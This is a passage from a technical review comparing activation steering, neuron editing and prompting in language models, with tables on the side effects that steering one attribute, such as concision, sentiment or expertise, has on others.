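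A symmetric measure makes the same prediction for both directions, so it can't get both right in such a case. But this asymmetry explains only part of cosine similarity's failure. Each pair of effects can be split into their average, which a symmetric measure could predict, and their differences from that average, which it couldn't. According to an appendix, the differences make up 35% to 41% of the matrix's total squared size. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore explain roughly 60%, while cosine similarity explained at most 23%.

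### Forecasting without steering

Ong and colleagues' own method uses the steering vector for the steered behaviour and a linear probe for the measured one. The probe predicts the judge's rating from the model's activations. For each model, they trained a probe for every behaviour on 1,288 to 2,039 replies generated without steering.

The probes read the residual stream four or five layers after the point where the steering vector enters. The method therefore also needs to estimate how the vector changes on the way. It does this with a matrix W, fitted on the same ordinary replies, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i and rⱼ is the probe for behaviour j, the forecast is

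(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Steering toward i should strengthen j if the result is positive and weaken j if it is negative. Swapping i and j changes the calculation, so the two predictions can have opposite signs.

The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of a steering vector without any data on that vector's effects. The figures are rank correlations for the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes reliably detected.

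| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Refined cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Steer the model, then apply the probes | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but falls far short of the limit. Steering the model and applying the probes to the resulting activations does little better, so most of the error must come from the probes rather than W. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes using measured side effects of other vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contain much of the information needed to predict side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text don't capture it.

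For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity was almost as accurate on its own top 10%, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and a matched comparison found no significant difference in any model. The method's advantage is therefore clearer for ranking side effects than for predicting their direction.

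Similarity is also poor at predicting which side effects will be largest. The top 10% ranked by similarity included only about a fifth of the largest effects. A list of the behaviours that changed most under other steering vectors included more of them. Some behaviours change easily whatever one steers, which would make the size of a side effect hard to predict from any measure of similarity between two attributes.

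### What this implies for neuron overlap

Overlap between neuron sets has some of the same limits as cosine similarity. If length and caveats in the example above were two neurons, both edits would use both neurons. The overlap would be 100%, yet one side effect would be positive and the other negative. When one set is larger, the percentage can depend on which set is the denominator, as it does for Dutch and Afrikaans in Llama 3.1 8B. But it can't be negative, so it can't predict whether a side effect will strengthen or weaken the other attribute.

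Overlap might still predict which attributes affect each other, or how strongly. Ong and colleagues didn't test this, because they never selected neurons. Ernst and colleagues found overlapping neuron sets for many related concepts, but didn't measure how steering one concept changed the others. Researchers could combine the two approaches by finding a neuron set for each behaviour, editing each set in turn and building the same kind of matrix. They could then check whether overlap predicts the size of the entries better than chance.

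A better predictor would probably multiply each neuron's change by its effect on the other attribute and add up the results, as in the earlier example of formality and politeness. Unlike overlap, this sum can be positive or negative, so it could also predict whether the other attribute increases or decreases.

### Side effects from a prompt alone

Side effects can also occur without editing a model's internals. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B to reply to messages in one of twelve styles, such as concise, expert or polite. Qwen3-8B then compared each reply with one written without a style instruction and judged which showed a given trait more strongly. A 50% win rate for the styled replies means the instruction had no effect on that trait.

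Replies to the "concise" prompt looked more expert than the neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons, and more helpful in only 23.2%. Some pairs of traits also affected each other in opposite directions:

| First and second trait | Asking for the first: win rate on the second | Asking for the second: win rate on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, efficient | 66.0% | 34.6% |
| Impartial, concise | 57.7% | 44.9% |
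| Empathetic, impartial | 57.6% | 40.1% |

Asking for both traits didn't always help. When the prompt asked Llama 3 8B to be concise and expert, the win rate was 48% for concision and 71% for expertise. Asking for expertise alone gave the same figures, so adding "concise" had no visible effect. When Cho and colleagues kept the concise prompt and added a steering vector for expertise, they restored expertise to 66%, but concision fell from 81% to 37%.

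Other side effects were easier to undo. Asking Qwen3-8B to be polite made it look less efficient, with a win rate of 44%. Asking for both politeness and efficiency raised efficiency to 64% and politeness from 70% to 98%.

Concise replies may look less expert because experts write longer answers in the training data, or because showing expertise takes more words. The judge's scores may also be biased toward longer replies, and no human raters checked them. If the link comes from the attributes themselves or from the judge, choosing different neurons won't remove it. But prompts also work by changing activations, so these results don't rule out shared neurons as the mechanism.

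Ong and colleagues' data suggest that steering itself adds some coupling between behaviours. When they scored ordinary replies from the unsteered models on all 67 behaviours, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, compared with about 64% in the matrix of steering effects. The behaviours therefore varied much more independently in ordinary replies than under steering. The comparison is only rough, because ordinary replies also differ in topic and task.

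### Positive text that becomes formal

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found a large side effect between two attributes that seem distinct. They studied diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and revise all positions together over many steps. To make the text more positive, they changed sparse autoencoder features that distinguish positive from negative film reviews.

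In SEDD, a model with 124 million parameters, changing 50 of these features raised the positive-sentiment score from 29.0% to 88.5% and the formality score from 57.7% to 94.5%. The table compares SEDD with MDLM, a model of the same size. Each cell gives the classifier scores for positive sentiment, then formality.

| Features changed | SEDD | MDLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% / 57.7% | 25.5% / 53.3% |
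| 5 | 53.5% / 77.5% | 65.0% / 46.0% |
| 10 | 65.0% / 80.0% | 75.0% / 51.5% |
| 20 | 71.5% / 90.0% | 84.0% / 55.5% |
| 50 | 88.5% / 94.5% | 92.0% / 67.0% |

SEDD and MDLM have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their training objective. When positive sentiment reached 65%, formality was 80% in SEDD and 46% in MDLM. The coupling therefore depends partly on what each model learned and which features the autoencoder found in it, not just on the attributes or the training data. In two larger models, changing 50 features raised formality from 73.5% to 91.5% (DREAM, 7 billion parameters) and from 77.8% to 84.5% (LLaDA, 8 billion).

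Zhou and colleagues attribute the growing side effect to lower-ranked features, which they say increasingly encode correlated attributes. This explanation fits the MDLM results, where formality rose clearly only after the first 20 features. It fits the SEDD results less well, where the first five features raised formality by about 0.8 points for each point of sentiment, compared with about 0.6 for all 50.

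The words the features promote suggest a simpler explanation for SEDD. One of its strongest positive features promotes "thence", and one of its strongest negative features promotes "disgusting" and "crap". Raising the first or lowering the second would make text both more positive and more formal.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, across their models and layers, two attributes shared an average of 1.1 of their top 20 features and never more than five. Excluding the shared features cut the highest cosine similarity between two attributes' edits from 0.734 to 0.145. But cosine similarity compares the edits themselves and doesn't measure their effect on the text, and Zhou and colleagues note that edits with low similarity can still interfere.

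Sentiment and formality had a similarity of 0.734 in one layer of MDLM, where steering sentiment with 20 features barely changed formality. In SEDD, their similarity was lower in every layer tested, but the side effect was much larger.

### Steering compared with prompting

If prompts have side effects too, the practical question is whether editing activations does any better. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. As in AxBench, each method had to make the model express one of up to 500 concepts while the model followed an unrelated instruction, and GPT-4o-mini rated concept expression from 0 to 2.

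The side-effect score averages the losses on eleven measures, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of each measure's range.

Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger side effects. A language model wrote the prompts, with one short instruction for each concept. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, learns a direction and adjusts its strength at every token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. Both increases were larger than prompting's, so activation steering can still be useful when the strength of the attribute matters more than the side effects.

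The next table shows some of the side effects in the 2B model, on 50 concepts. Each cell gives the result for English prompts, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. All three measures use the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
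| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The last row shows results for the simple kind of steering vector that Ong and colleagues used. It did much worse than prompting on all three measures. In the other languages, its side effects more than doubled while its effect on the concept stayed the same, so side effects measured on one kind of prompt may not predict those on another well.

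AUSteer, the method closest to a neuron intervention, does not appear among the 2B results for different languages, which leave out methods that improved the combined score for expression, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1. AUSteer only multiplies existing activations, which may be a poor way to introduce a concept the reply would otherwise lack.

Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved the other measures, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so the gains came from the particular concept and not from general disruption. Because the side-effect score is an average, a gain of 0.2 on one measure cancels a loss of 0.2 on another. The score also covers abilities and safety rather than style, so it doesn't show whether prompting separates formality from politeness better than steering does.

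The attribute also seems to matter. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the replies showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
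| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works well for general dispositions but poorly for roles that require specific knowledge. Even where steering matched prompting, it may have made replies much less relevant and coherent. Across all behaviours, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. These averages may exaggerate the damage, because the study tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 and coherence fell close to zero at the highest strengths. The study also applied every vector at layer 15, which may not be the best layer for every behaviour.

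They also tested whether the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples predicts how well it steers. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was close to zero (−0.045). The paper describes this distance as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which of the two failed to predict steering. Several neuron-selection rules also rely on differences in activations, but they use them to choose neurons for a single attribute, not to predict which attributes will be easy to steer.
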